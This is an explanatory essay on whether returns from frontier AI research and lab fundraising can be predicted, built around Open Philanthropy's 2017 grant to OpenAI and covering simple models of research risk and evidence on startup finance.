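# Is progress in training frontier AI models predictable enough for the money spent on it to be counted on in advance?

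## The question, and the 2017 grant that raised it

An AI lab, which may be a company or a charity, has to rent or buy chips, hire researchers and run months of experiments before anyone knows how good its large AI model is. People who fund or follow this work disagree about how much they can know beforehand. Some think research at the leading edge is close to a lottery, where more money buys more tickets. Others think labs raise money about as dependably as other technology startups. Still others think most of the spending now goes into engineering whose results a lab can calculate in advance.

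This disagreement has practical consequences because the bills are large and some fall due years after the contract is signed. Much of it came out in an argument about a single grant from 2017.

### What a lab pays for

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. A training run is one continuous effort to fit those numbers to data. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The computers repeat this over an enormous body of text for weeks or months.

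The calculation this requires is called compute. The word refers both to the number of arithmetic operations and to the hardware time needed to perform them. Chips and electricity cost money by the hour, so at any given time a dollar budget converts fairly directly into an amount of compute.

Loss is the measure of prediction error that training reduces, so lower is better. For text, the loss on a single word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. A network that has learned nothing and gives equal probability to 50,000 possible words has a loss of about 10.8. Researchers track the average loss over many words. This is an unusually clean measurement, but people buy models for practical uses, such as writing working computer code or answering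 medical questions correctly, which researchers call downstream tasks.

A frontier model is one whose general performance is at or near the best available at the time. A lab that starts a training run today wants a model that will be near the top when the run ends, and by then its rivals will have finished runs of their own. So the lab has to guess at its rivals' progress as well as its own.

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to investors for cash, usually enough to last until it can show further progress. The valuation is the price for the whole company implied by that sale. If investors pay $100 million for a tenth of the company, the valuation is $1 billion. The lower the valuation, the more of the company its owners give up for the same cash. Runway is how long an organisation can operate before its money runs out. An organisation that has $30 million and spends $10 million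 a year has three years of runway. If it decides to train a model that costs twice as much, its runway may fall to eighteen months.

Whether progress is predictable enough for a lab depends on how badly a disappointing training run would hurt it. A lab with two years of money left can absorb a disappointing run and try again, while one with two months left must first persuade someone to fund another attempt. The same odds can therefore be comfortable for one lab and ruinous for another.

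### The grant

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. At that stage it had no shares to sell and relied on donations. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that looks for unusually effective uses of philanthropic money, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. It published a long explanation (Open Philanthropy, 2017), partly because the $30 million total was so much larger than its other grants in the field. The grant was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

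"Recommended" here means that Open Philanthropy referred the grant to Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which provided the money. According to a commenter in *lukeprog s quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Good Ventures almost never turned down a grant referred by Open Philanthropy in those years, so in practice Open Philanthropy's recommendation decided the matter.

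OpenAI had first asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this broader arrangement. It said it made the grant more for the partnership than for what the money would fund. It wanted to be close to one of the few groups outside universities and government that employed top researchers, were advancing the state of the art and openly aimed at "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, a London lab owned by Google, fitted this description best. A third company, Vicarious, might have fitted too, but it published too little about its work for Open Philanthropy to judge. Open Philanthropy expected that working closely with such a group would let it encourage safety research and learn how the field worked.

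Several of Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the size of the grant concerned uncertainty. It was willing to spend a lot of money on a fairly small chance of a very large effect. It placed AI among the most "unpredictable" areas of science, and it considered plans for ten or more years ahead so unreliable that it preferred a working relationship with an important lab to backing any one line of research. It thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within twenty years. It was also comfortable with the share of OpenAI's budget it would provide, because OpenAI had other significant sources of money.

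In its explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy did not forecast what OpenAI's researchers would produce with $30 million. The questions it set itself for later reviews concerned its own influence, how far its values still matched those of OpenAI's leaders, and whether OpenAI was still among the few leading groups in talent and likely progress. None was about a particular research result. This was a sensible way to fund work whose results can't be foreseen, but it also makes the 2017 document weak evidence on whether anyone could have foreseen them.

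Open Philanthropy disclosed that the people involved were close. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff also reviewed the text before publication. The Amodeis later helped to found Anthropic, a competing lab, and Karnofsky has since written that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic and also holds equity in OpenAI. Karnofsky's board seat outlasted the three years of payments. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber found him among the directors in OpenAI's tax filing for 2021.

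### The argument over what the money did

As OpenAI became famous, the grant attracted critics. Their main worry was that funding a lab that is trying to advance the state of the art could bring powerful AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe. Defenders answered that the board seat gave the funder influence over an organisation that would have existed anyway. Both sides could be right, since the seat may have done good while the money did harm. Weighing the two requires an estimate of how much difference the money made.

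The discussion started from a narrower question. In a post titled *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, someone asked whether anything was known about how Open Philanthropy had used its influence. The author posted it on two sites but got answers only on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing the most good with limited resources.

Dustin Moskovitz replied himself. He said that a board member's influence is generally hard to establish, that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leadership to spend time on safety and governance, and that legal limits might apply to what anyone could share. He took the underlying question to be whether the benefits outweighed the harms. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have held its next fundraising sooner than 2019, when it raised money and created its for-profit arm, and that the original donors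 might have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up at effectively zero.

A critic can accept that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, since it was already more than a year old in March 2017, and still think that it would have moved more slowly. But Moskovitz was nearly as firm about speed. He doubted that the grant had added to the pace at all, and he hoped that it had even slowed things down.

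Another commenter was not persuaded, and asked whether OpenAI would have had enough to show by 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, if it had had $30 million less and a correspondingly shorter runway. Moskovitz replied that it need not have been all or nothing, since a less impressive lab could have raised a smaller sum. The commenter then compared the research itself to paying for draws from an urn that holds few winning balls, and Moskovitz said he had watched machine-learning companies raise money as straightforwardly as other tech startups.

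Moskovitz has an obvious interest in the answer. The money came from his foundation, and if it brought dangerous AI closer, he helped to pay for that. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, so he has a stake in how people regard the funding of AI labs generally. Part of his case rests on messages from 2016 and a conversation with Karnofsky, which outsiders can't check. But he has firsthand experience with investors. He sat on the board of Vicarious, which Open Philanthropy had found too opaque to judge, and saw it through many rounds of funding, so his testimony about how investors behave deserves more weight than his verdict on his own grant.

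No one can observe what would have happened without the $30 million grant in 2017, so any estimate of its effect has to rest on a general belief about how reliably labs turn money into results and results into more money.

### Five meanings of "predictable"

Arguments about this general belief go wrong easily, because "predictable" can refer to at least five different things.

1. A training run reaches the loss that its planners forecast. The lab trains a series of small models, fits a formula that relates their loss to model size, data and compute (a scaling law), and reads off the value for a much larger run. When the run ends, there are two numbers to compare.

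2. The loss brings the abilities that people hoped for. This is a forecast about downstream tasks. It needs a further link, from average error over a mass of text to, say, the share of programming problems that the model solves.

3. Research finds a better method. What the lab would like to foresee here is a discovery, such as a new design for the network or a new way to train it. A formula that researchers have fitted to the existing method does not tell them when somebody will improve on it, or by how much.

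4. Investors supply the next round. This is a forecast about people with money. They look at results, but also at the founders' reputations, at competitors and at what else they could do with the cash.

5. Revenue covers the cost. Customers have to want the model, at a price above what it costs to run, and for long enough to pay back the training before something newer replaces it.

A person can consistently accept some of these claims and deny others. An engineer may trust the loss forecast to a decimal place and not know whether the model will be good at law. A venture capitalist may think research is a gamble and still fund it every year, because a portfolio of ten gambles needs only one large win. The labs in that portfolio then have fairly dependable funding even though their results are hard to predict. A company can also produce excellent models on schedule and lose money on them because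 a rival has cut its prices.

The donor behind the 2017 grant considered the whole field unpredictable but was patient, so OpenAI could plan on $10 million a year for three years. This made part of its budget predictable without making its experiments any more predictable.

How far ahead the forecast looks also matters. A lab may need to predict a training run's loss only a few weeks before the run starts, but to make a compute commitment (a contract to pay for computing capacity in later years), it has to forecast revenue several years ahead. Anyone who says progress is predictable enough to count on should be able to say which kind of progress and how far ahead.

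The two commenters were partly talking about different things. The one who used the urn was thinking of the search for better methods, and Moskovitz was thinking mostly of investors. Both could be right about their own subject. They still disagreed about whether a lab whose expensive experiments had produced little in 2017 or 2018 would have found someone to fund the next ones.

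## The view that frontier research is like a lottery

The commenter who doubted that OpenAI would have found new backers after poor results believed that nobody in 2017 could tell in advance which experiments with neural networks would succeed. On this view, nobody could be certain that a given sum spent on time on GPUs (the graphics processors on which labs train their models) would produce a model impressive enough to raise a larger sum in the next funding round.

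Suppose OpenAI's researchers had run an expensive experiment that year and got nothing impressive from it. They would have had to either abandon the approach or change some hyperparameters (the settings researchers fix before a run begins) and pay for another attempt. The amount of money they had left might have determined which they did. To that extent, a lab can make up for bad luck by spending more on further attempts, and it needs less money if an early attempt succeeds.

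The commenter limited this claim to research that aims to advance the state of the art. It doesn't cover companies that build products on known methods, even if they raise money smoothly. The commenter also meant the urn, which Moskovitz rejected as a bad analogy, as an extreme illustration of the view. Showing that research is less random than an urn therefore does not refute the milder claim that it was random enough in 2017 for $30 million to matter.

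The choice between giving up and trying again is hard partly because an experiment can fail either because the idea is bad or because the researchers coded it badly. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) looks at this problem in automated research, where software proposes ideas, writes programs to test them and carries on with whichever scored best. Several programs can implement the same written idea correctly and still score differently. In a case from the middle of the range, twelve programs for the same idea scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on 160 test questions, a gap of two questions. That is enough to mislead someone choosing between two similar ideas but hardly enough to hide a breakthrough, so it supports the commenter's point only for small improvements.

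### The urn in numbers

In the commenter's urn, each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which represents a hugely impressive model. Nobody has measured the real figures, but these placeholders show how the value of extra money depends on what a lab already has.

A single draw fails with probability 0.99. If the draws are independent, n draws all fail with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

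A lab spends $100 million on average to get its first win. If m is the average number of draws it needs, then m = 1 + 0.99m, because the lab always pays for one draw and 99 times in 100 still needs an average of m more. This gives m = 100. The median cost is lower, at about $69 million, because a few very unlucky labs pull the average up. A lab that wants to be 95% sure of a win needs about $298 million.

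An extra $30 million makes a difference only if the lab's other n draws all fail. Its value is therefore the chance that they all fail, 0.99ⁿ, multiplied by the 26% chance that thirty more draws include a winner.

| Money the lab already has | Chance of a win | Chance with $30 million more | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 26.0% | 26.0 |
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 |
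| $300 million | 95.1% | 96.4% | 1.3 |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 |

The commenter acknowledged that the increase must be small if OpenAI had access to much more than $30 million. So whether the grant mattered depends largely on how much other money OpenAI could actually get.

It also depends on the placeholder numbers. If only one ball in a thousand wins, the average cost of a win is $1 billion, and an extra $30 million adds about one percentage point to the chance of winning, even for a lab that already has $1 billion. If one in ten wins, the first $30 million brings the chance to 96%, and the next $30 million adds little. The effect of extra money depends on the lab's budget relative to the average cost of a win, and nobody in the argument had an estimate of that cost.

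The simple urn also has an awkward consequence for the view it is meant to illustrate. If the prize is worth more than $100 million, the first draw is a good buy, and because a losing draw doesn't change the odds, the next draw after a hundred failures is just as good a buy.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) proves a much more general result of this kind. A searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes and knows the cost of opening each one and the probability of each reward it might contain. She opens one box at a time, stops when she likes and keeps the best reward she has found. Each box has a reservation price, the guaranteed reward that would leave her indifferent between stopping with it and opening the box. She should next open the box with the highest reservation price, and stop once she holds a reward that beats the reservation price of every box still closed.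 If she does not discount later rewards, a box that costs c to open and contains a prize R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a reservation price of R − c/p.

For a draw from the urn, that is the prize minus $100 million. It stays the same after every failure, so a searcher who was right to start should continue until she wins. Well-informed investors with enough money would therefore never abandon an unlucky lab. The lottery view can explain how OpenAI might have lost its backers only if something is added to the simple urn model.

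### If nobody knows the odds

The lottery comparison leaves out that nobody who funds research knows the odds of success. Each failure is slight evidence that those odds are low.

Statisticians often describe this kind of uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a curve set by two numbers that shows how plausible each possible value of an unknown chance is. Beta(1, 99) has an average of 1 in 100, so an investor who starts from it has the same first estimate as before. Each failure adds one to the second number, so after n failures the estimate is 1/(100 + n). After 100 failures it has halved to 0.5%, and another draw is worth its price only if the prize exceeds $200 million.

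If the prize is $150 million, investors should pay for draws until the estimated chance of winning per draw falls to 1 in 150, which happens after fifty failures, and then stop. About two labs in three would reach that point without a win under these beliefs. Stopping is reasonable given what the investors know, but it cuts off some labs that are worth funding. A lab whose true chance is 1% a draw would win at an average cost of $100 million, well below the prize, yet it has a 60% chance of failing fifty times in a row and losing its backers.

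This strengthens the lottery view a good deal, since bad luck can now end a lab's funding even if every investor is rational. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gives another reason for investors to be wary. He argued that in risky ventures outsiders cannot separate bad luck from bad decisions, and that insuring inventors against failure would weaken their motive to succeed. An investor who sees fifty failures therefore has to question the researchers' decisions and effort as well as the odds of success.

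The timing of extra money also matters. If a donor pays for thirty more draws after the investors have left, the lab's overall chance of a win rises from about 34% to 45%. If the donor pays for the first thirty draws instead, investors who see them all fail will pay for only twenty more before giving up. The lab's overall chance is then still about 34%, and the grant has only saved the investors some money. Showing that a particular early grant made a difference therefore requires showing that other funders would not have paid for the same experiments.

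When the odds are unknown, a large budget is also less likely to produce a win. A 95% chance of a win now costs about $1.9 billion, compared with $298 million for the simple urn. The average cost of a first win is infinite, because a small share of the possible urns contain almost no winning balls, and searching one of those takes nearly forever.

### If failures teach something

Researchers usually remember what they have already tried, so their work is not like drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back. In *The Economics of Invention* (1959), a survey of what economists, historians and research directors had written about invention, Nelson instead compared an inventor in a field with little underlying knowledge to someone looking for a needle in a haystack one handful at a time. Edison looked for a workable light bulb this way, and Goodyear for a better rubber.

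Suppose a haystack has a hundred handfuls, the needle is certainly in one of them, and each costs $1 million to search. Because nobody needs to search the same handful twice, the average cost falls to about $50 million and the total can never exceed $100 million. After fifty failures, the chance of finding the needle in the next handful has doubled to 2%. With an urn of unknown odds, the same fifty failures cut the chance of success on the next draw by a third. Fifty failures can therefore be a good reason to continue or to stop, depending on how sure the funder is that there is a needle.

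Theory shortens the search further. In Nelson's example, the contact method of making sulphuric acid, chemists knew enough to work out on paper how most alternatives would turn out and had to try only a few. Arrow similarly argued that it makes sense to begin with a wide variety of projects and drop the less promising ones as evidence comes in, because researchers start out unsure which of many possibilities is right and each study reduces that uncertainty.

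All this weakens the lottery view, since the cost of success becomes easier to predict when each failure narrows the search. Money still matters, though. If a lab with $70 million receives $30 million more, it can finish searching the haystack, which raises its chance of success from 70% to 100%. In the simple urn, the same money would raise its chance by only 13 percentage points.

The lab may also be unable to keep what it learns to itself. Arrow noted that information leaks when staff change employers, and that using an invention reveals at least part of it. One lab's failures can therefore shorten its rivals' search.

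### If the experiments share a flaw

Experiments are not independent chances if they all rest on the same assumption, for example that a certain network design will keep improving as it grows. Suppose the assumption has a 50% chance of being right, and each draw has a 2% chance of winning if it is right and no chance if it is wrong. The average chance per draw is still 1%, but a lab with $200 million now has a 49% chance of a win, and spending more can add at most one percentage point.

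Shared flaws make success harder to predict, which supports the lottery view, but they undermine its other claim, that a lab can make up for bad luck by spending more. Spending more on the same approach soon stops helping, so the lab does better to divide its money among different approaches. If it puts $100 million into each of two approaches that rest on separate assumptions, its chance of at least one success is about 68%.

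Many of the research directors Nelson quoted recommended parallel efforts for this reason. He also reported that a group at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had studied military development projects and found that the more successful ones tested several alternatives early. Weitzman's rule doesn't cover connected boxes. He thought it plausible that Pandora should favour a box whose contents reveal a lot about the others, but he saw no simple way to turn this into a rule.

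### If a draw is too big to split

A lab can run parallel efforts only if it can afford more than one. Researchers can try many ideas cheaply on small networks, but if the prize is a large and impressive model, someone eventually has to pay to train one.

If thirty draws are bundled into a single run at the same odds per dollar, the run costs $30 million and has a 26% chance of success. A lab with $29 million has no chance. A lab with $100 million can pay for three runs and has $10 million left over. Another $10 million would not help it, but another $20 million would pay for a fourth run and raise its chance of success by more than ten percentage points. Bundling therefore makes the commenter's argument much stronger for a lab just short of the price of a run, but for most other labs a modest grant matters less than in the simple urn.

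Large runs also waste money. A lab with $100 million that does $1 million runs one at a time can stop as soon as one succeeds, so it spends about $63 million on average. If it does a single $100 million run with the same 63% chance of success, it always spends the full $100 million.

Arrow thought that private companies could best handle the risk of research if they were large and ran many projects, each small compared with the company's revenue. The company would then insure itself, because its successes would pay for its failures. This doesn't work for a young lab whose next training run will take half of its money.

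C. J. Hitch of RAND, in a comment printed with Arrow's paper, described how military aviation projects became too large for this kind of insurance. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps would announce roughly what kind of aircraft it wanted, and companies built prototypes at their own expense. The Air Corps flew them all and gave the production contract to the winner. By the time Hitch wrote, a new aircraft or missile cost between $500 million and $2 billion to develop, and the Air Force usually chose one company's drawings and paid to develop only that design. Hitch thought this was far from ideal because the companies' estimates were most optimistic at that stage. The RAND studies that Nelson cited found that cost estimates based on paper designs were often wrong by a factor of five or more.

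A tight budget can change what a lab tries as well as how often it tries. Weitzman gives the example of a research department that will use only one of two new processes. The alpha process costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal odds. The omega process costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a one in five chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet a department that can afford to develop both should start with omega, because if omega succeeds it can skip alpha. The advantage is slight (56.3 for starting with omega, 55.9 for starting with alpha), but the reasoning is general. A searcher with enough money to continue after a failure should try the long shots early. A department with money for only one project should choose alpha, and a lab that could soon run out of money likewise has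 reason to avoid the long shots that might produce a major advance.

### How uncertain invention has been in practice

Arrow's argument that research is uncertain is true almost by definition. Research produces information, and anyone who could predict the result perfectly would already have that information. Some uncertainty therefore always remains, but the argument holds whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%.

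According to Nelson, experienced scientists and research managers broadly agreed that attempts at a marked advance in the state of the art are very uncertain, while attempts to improve something that already exists involve relatively little uncertainty. Decades later, the commenter made nearly the same distinction between advancing machine learning and applying it.

The failure rates he reports are well below the urn's 99%. Booz, Allen and Hamilton, a consulting firm, had asked 120 large companies what percentage of their research projects never led to a product or process in commercial use. The median answer was 60%, and no company reported less than 50%. But the survey covered ordinary corporate research, including modest improvements, and reaching commercial use is much easier than producing a model that astonishes investors. A study of British companies is stronger evidence against the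 idea that managers can forecast results, because the returns they had estimated for their projects bore almost no relation to the returns they got.

Nelson also described an opposing tradition, in which the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan had argued that inventions accumulate from many small details and become inevitable once conditions are right. Several people developed working steamboats within a few years of one another, which is hard to explain if each success was luck. Nelson replied that Gilfillan might be right about the broad average, but that any single effort was still far from predictable.

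Both can be true in the urn example. If fifty labs receive $30 million each, each has a 26% chance of a win. Most will fail, but on average thirteen will succeed, and it is practically certain that at least one will. The field as a whole would then make dependable progress, even though someone who had lent money to one lab would probably lose it. Steady progress across AI would therefore not show that any one lab could have counted on success.

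The wins also vary enormously in value. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The most valuable tenth of each set took between 48% and 93% of total returns. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* gives similarly skewed estimates for patents from a 1986 study by Pakes. The bottom half of French patents accounted for less than 2% of total value and the top tenth for almost 69%. For German patents, those shares were about 7% and 47%.

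With the simple urn, a funder can average out the luck fairly easily. Someone who pays for 1,000 draws can expect ten wins, give or take about three, and all the prizes are the same size. When one success in a portfolio can be worth more than all the others together, the average return settles very slowly as projects are added. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that a lot of variation remains even with a large number of projects. They also thought that a programme with many failures might be doing well, and that people should judge it by its few big successes.

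However, skewed returns alone don't prove that research is a lottery. Film stars' incomes are also very unequal, and some of that inequality is foreseeable. The urn comparison holds only if people also can't pick the winners beforehand, and the British study of estimated and actual returns is better evidence of that than any distribution of patent values.

*New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, which studied how businesses adapted to the web and to mobile phones, found that incremental adaptation was widespread across regions and industries, while success from novel work was rare but produced the largest value. This fits the commenter's claim, which is limited to state-of-the-art research, better than a general claim that technology is a gamble.

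### The hardware lottery

The word "lottery" also has another common meaning in AI. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses it for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but they had to run them on general-purpose processors, which were very slow at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. In the 2000s they began to use graphics processors, chips designed for video games and animation that happened to be good at doing many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

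Each draw from the commenter's urn has its own chance of success, so a lab that fails can pay to try again. In Hooker's lottery, an idea that does not suit the current chips will work poorly for everyone who tries it on them, however often they try. A researcher in 1990 with ten times the budget would have bought more machines that were wrong for the idea. Hooker's argument also gives funders a reason to be careful about what they conclude from failures, since decades of poor results from neural networks turned out to be weak evidence against them.

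Hooker expected the problem to get worse as manufacturers designed chips around methods that were already commercially successful. Capsule networks, a newer design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that most of the field uses. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about Transformers, the network design behind most language models. If engineers keep building hardware to suit Transformers, researchers may neglect alternatives that could prove better in the long run, such as diffusion models for text. To test such an idea fairly, a lab might first have to develop a chip for it, which Hooker estimated usually costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years.

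## The view that AI labs are funded as predictably as other startups

Dustin Moskovitz objected to the urn analogy because a lab can stay in business without drawing a winning ball. It only has to persuade somebody to pay for the next year or two of work, and he had seen many machine-learning companies do that as easily as other technology startups. He did not claim that OpenAI's researchers knew in 2017 which experiments would work.

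### A smaller round instead of no round

Moskovitz thought that Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was the wrong test of whether OpenAI could have managed without the grant. A lab that is missing $30 million has to raise only that much, at whatever valuation it can get, and use it to reach a more impressive model. He expected a model good enough to raise $30 million to be much less capable than one good enough to raise $1 billion.

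On this account, a bad year mostly lowers a lab's share price. A lab that needs $30 million might sell a tenth of itself at a valuation of $300 million in a good year, and half of itself at $60 million after a disappointing one. The founders keep much less of the company, but the research continues. *Using Machine Learning to Demystify Startups’ Funding, Post-Money Valuation, and Success* (Ang, Chia and Saghafian, 2022) describes this as a normal part of startup finance. A struggling company may still raise further rounds, often at a lower share price (a "down round").

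However, the price can fall only so far. If investors think the company will be worth only $25 million after it receives their $30 million, they would expect to lose money even if they owned all of it. Well before that point, a round may leave so few shares for the researchers that they take jobs elsewhere. A lower valuation therefore helps a lab raise money after a moderate disappointment, but not once investors believe the research is worth less than it costs.

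The smaller round also has to be large enough to pay for a result that convinces investors. If the next impressive model costs $60 million to train, a lab that raises $30 million may only be able to cover salaries and small experiments before it has to raise money again.

### What persuaded investors in Vicarious

Moskovitz based his view partly on his time on the board of Vicarious, a Californian company founded in 2010 to build AI on principles taken from the brain. For most of its life it was purely a research lab. He recalled that raising money took someone who got excited about the story, and smaller performance milestones along the way.

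In 2013, for example, Vicarious announced a program that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Outsiders could see that this was progress, though it was a long way from general AI. The next year the company raised $40 million from investors including Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

Vicarious later tried robotics and earned a little revenue, which according to Moskovitz made investors value it less. He didn't explain why, but it's probably because investors can value a company without sales on what it might become, whereas they compare a robotics firm with $2 million of sales to others of that size. If so, a lab with modest results may find it easier to raise money before it tries to sell anything. Its funding would then be more dependable, but for a reason that has little to do with how well its research is going.

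His account concerns one company, Vicarious. His foundation, Good Ventures, led a $15 million round for it in 2012, so he was one of the investors the story had persuaded. In 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought Vicarious for a reported $100 million, less than it had raised. Vicarious had found backers for about a decade without producing a frontier model.

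### Founders who raise money before they have results

Moskovitz thought funding was especially straightforward for teams with great professional backgrounds, and he counted OpenAI's team among them. Several recent rounds support his view. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three former colleagues in August 2026 to automate scientific research. UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion* reported that the company closed a seed round (a startup's first substantial funding) of that size within months. A typical seed round is between $100,000 and $2 million, according to Ang and colleagues. Discovery Loop had 43 employees and said that its AI agents had completed more than 5,000 cycles of improvements to its models and infrastructure. It had not disclosed what it would sell, when, or how it would make money, according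 to Inc. Russia.

Safe Superintelligence has gone further without a product. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company in 2024 and said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion and then $2 billion, which brought its valuation to $32 billion, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*. In July 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, invested a reported $5 billion. The deal also gave the lab access to Nvidia's newest computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

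The Chinese journalist 余 (2026) reported in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that the lab gave Nvidia rare access to its secret research before Nvidia invested. Xataka reasoned that Nvidia would not have invested so much without being reasonably sure that the research would produce results. But Nvidia also had a commercial motive. According to 余, the lab had relied mainly on Google's chips, and the deal brought it over to Nvidia's. A supplier that invests in its customers can benefit even if their research disappoints, so its investment is weaker evidence about the research than one from an investor who only wants a return on the shares.

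Thinking Machines Lab is a better test of what happens when a lab loses some of its appeal. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for it in 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. Investors were largely backing her reputation and that of the OpenAI researchers who had joined her, according to Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones*. Several of those researchers then left. Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, wrote that the lab had lost a third of its team.

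Late in 2025 Thinking Machines Lab hoped for a valuation of $50 billion but did not get it. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* reported talks the following year at $40 billion or more. By then the company had released its Inkling model, and its revenue had passed $100 million a year. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) described a round of $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia. In early November 2026 the round was close but still not finished, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), which cited Business Insider.

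This looks much like what Moskovitz described. The company could not raise money at one valuation, and investors then showed interest at a lower one. But the lower valuation was still more than three times the previous one, so the lab was hardly in trouble. It also had $2 billion from its first round to cover expenses while the talks dragged on, and a lab with three months of cash could not have waited.

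### Paying for research in stages

An investor can sensibly fund a project that will probably fail if most of the money is due only after an early test succeeds. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, explain this with a project that costs $110 to bring to market and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, but is otherwise worth nothing. Its average value is $100, so an investor who has to pay the full cost at once loses $10 on average and should refuse.

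Suppose the investor can pay for a small test first. One time in ten the test goes well, and the project's chance of success rises to 10%. Otherwise it falls to zero. After a good result, the project is worth $1,000 on average, which leaves an expected profit of $890 after the $110 cost. Because good results come only one time in ten, the investor should be willing to pay up to $89 for the test, and so to start a project that made no sense as a single bet.

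The test doesn't change the project's overall chance of success, which is still 1%. It is valuable because, in nine cases out of ten, the investor learns in time not to spend the $110. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, use the same example in millions of dollars to show that a cheaper test allows for a much more expensive second stage. If the test costs $8.9 million, the second stage can cost at most $11 million, but if the test costs $5.5 million, the second stage can cost up to $45 million.

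Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, work roughly this way. They tie each payment to a milestone that should settle a particular doubt, such as whether the technology works or whether customers will buy it. Their contracts often let them replace the chief executive. They also tend to bring a new investor into each round, so that someone with no stake in the earlier decisions checks the price. The small milestones at Vicarious fit this pattern well.

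But staged financing only works if investors are prepared to stop funding a project. In the example, nine projects in ten should lose their funding after the test, and an investor who intended to pay the $110 whatever the result would gain nothing from testing. If AI labs are funded like other startups, their investors expect to abandon many of the companies they back.

It also works badly where the first informative test is expensive. Kerr and colleagues describe how venture capital firms briefly invested heavily in solar power and biofuels, then largely withdrew from renewable energy production because the companies had to build large plants before anyone could tell whether the technology was practical. A lab that can learn most of what it needs from small networks suits these investors much better than one that has to train a $100 million model to find out whether its idea works.

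### How startups usually turn out

Kerr and colleagues examined American startups that received their first early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, and those companies produced about half of the total returns. They had to estimate the value of many companies that had failed or been sold quietly, but found that the results held under a wide range of assumptions.

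They also had data from one successful venture capital firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. Its partners had scored each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The partners could barely tell future successes from failures among the companies they funded. They may still have been good at turning down hopeless companies, which the data didn't cover.

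Venture capital doesn't help companies survive longer, either. Of the startups that received it between 1986 and 1997, 75% had closed by 2007, compared with 66% of similar startups without it. But the surviving venture-backed startups employed 3.6 times as many people as the whole venture-backed group had at the start.

So even if Moskovitz is right that AI labs are funded like other startups, more than half of them could be expected to lose their investors' money.

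Being funded as predictably as other startups wouldn't guarantee a lab steady funding either. Ang and colleagues cite figures from the research firm CB Insights for 1,100 American startups that had raised a seed round. Fewer than half raised a second round, and only 15% eventually raised a fourth. If each of the three later rounds were equally hard to raise, a startup would have about a 53% chance of raising each one. Some of these companies no longer needed outside money, and others had probably found a buyer, so the figures overstate how often investors refused. Even so, a lab whose next round was only as certain as an ordinary startup's could not plan a two-year research programme around it. Moskovitz's case depends on labs with well-known founders doing much better than that.

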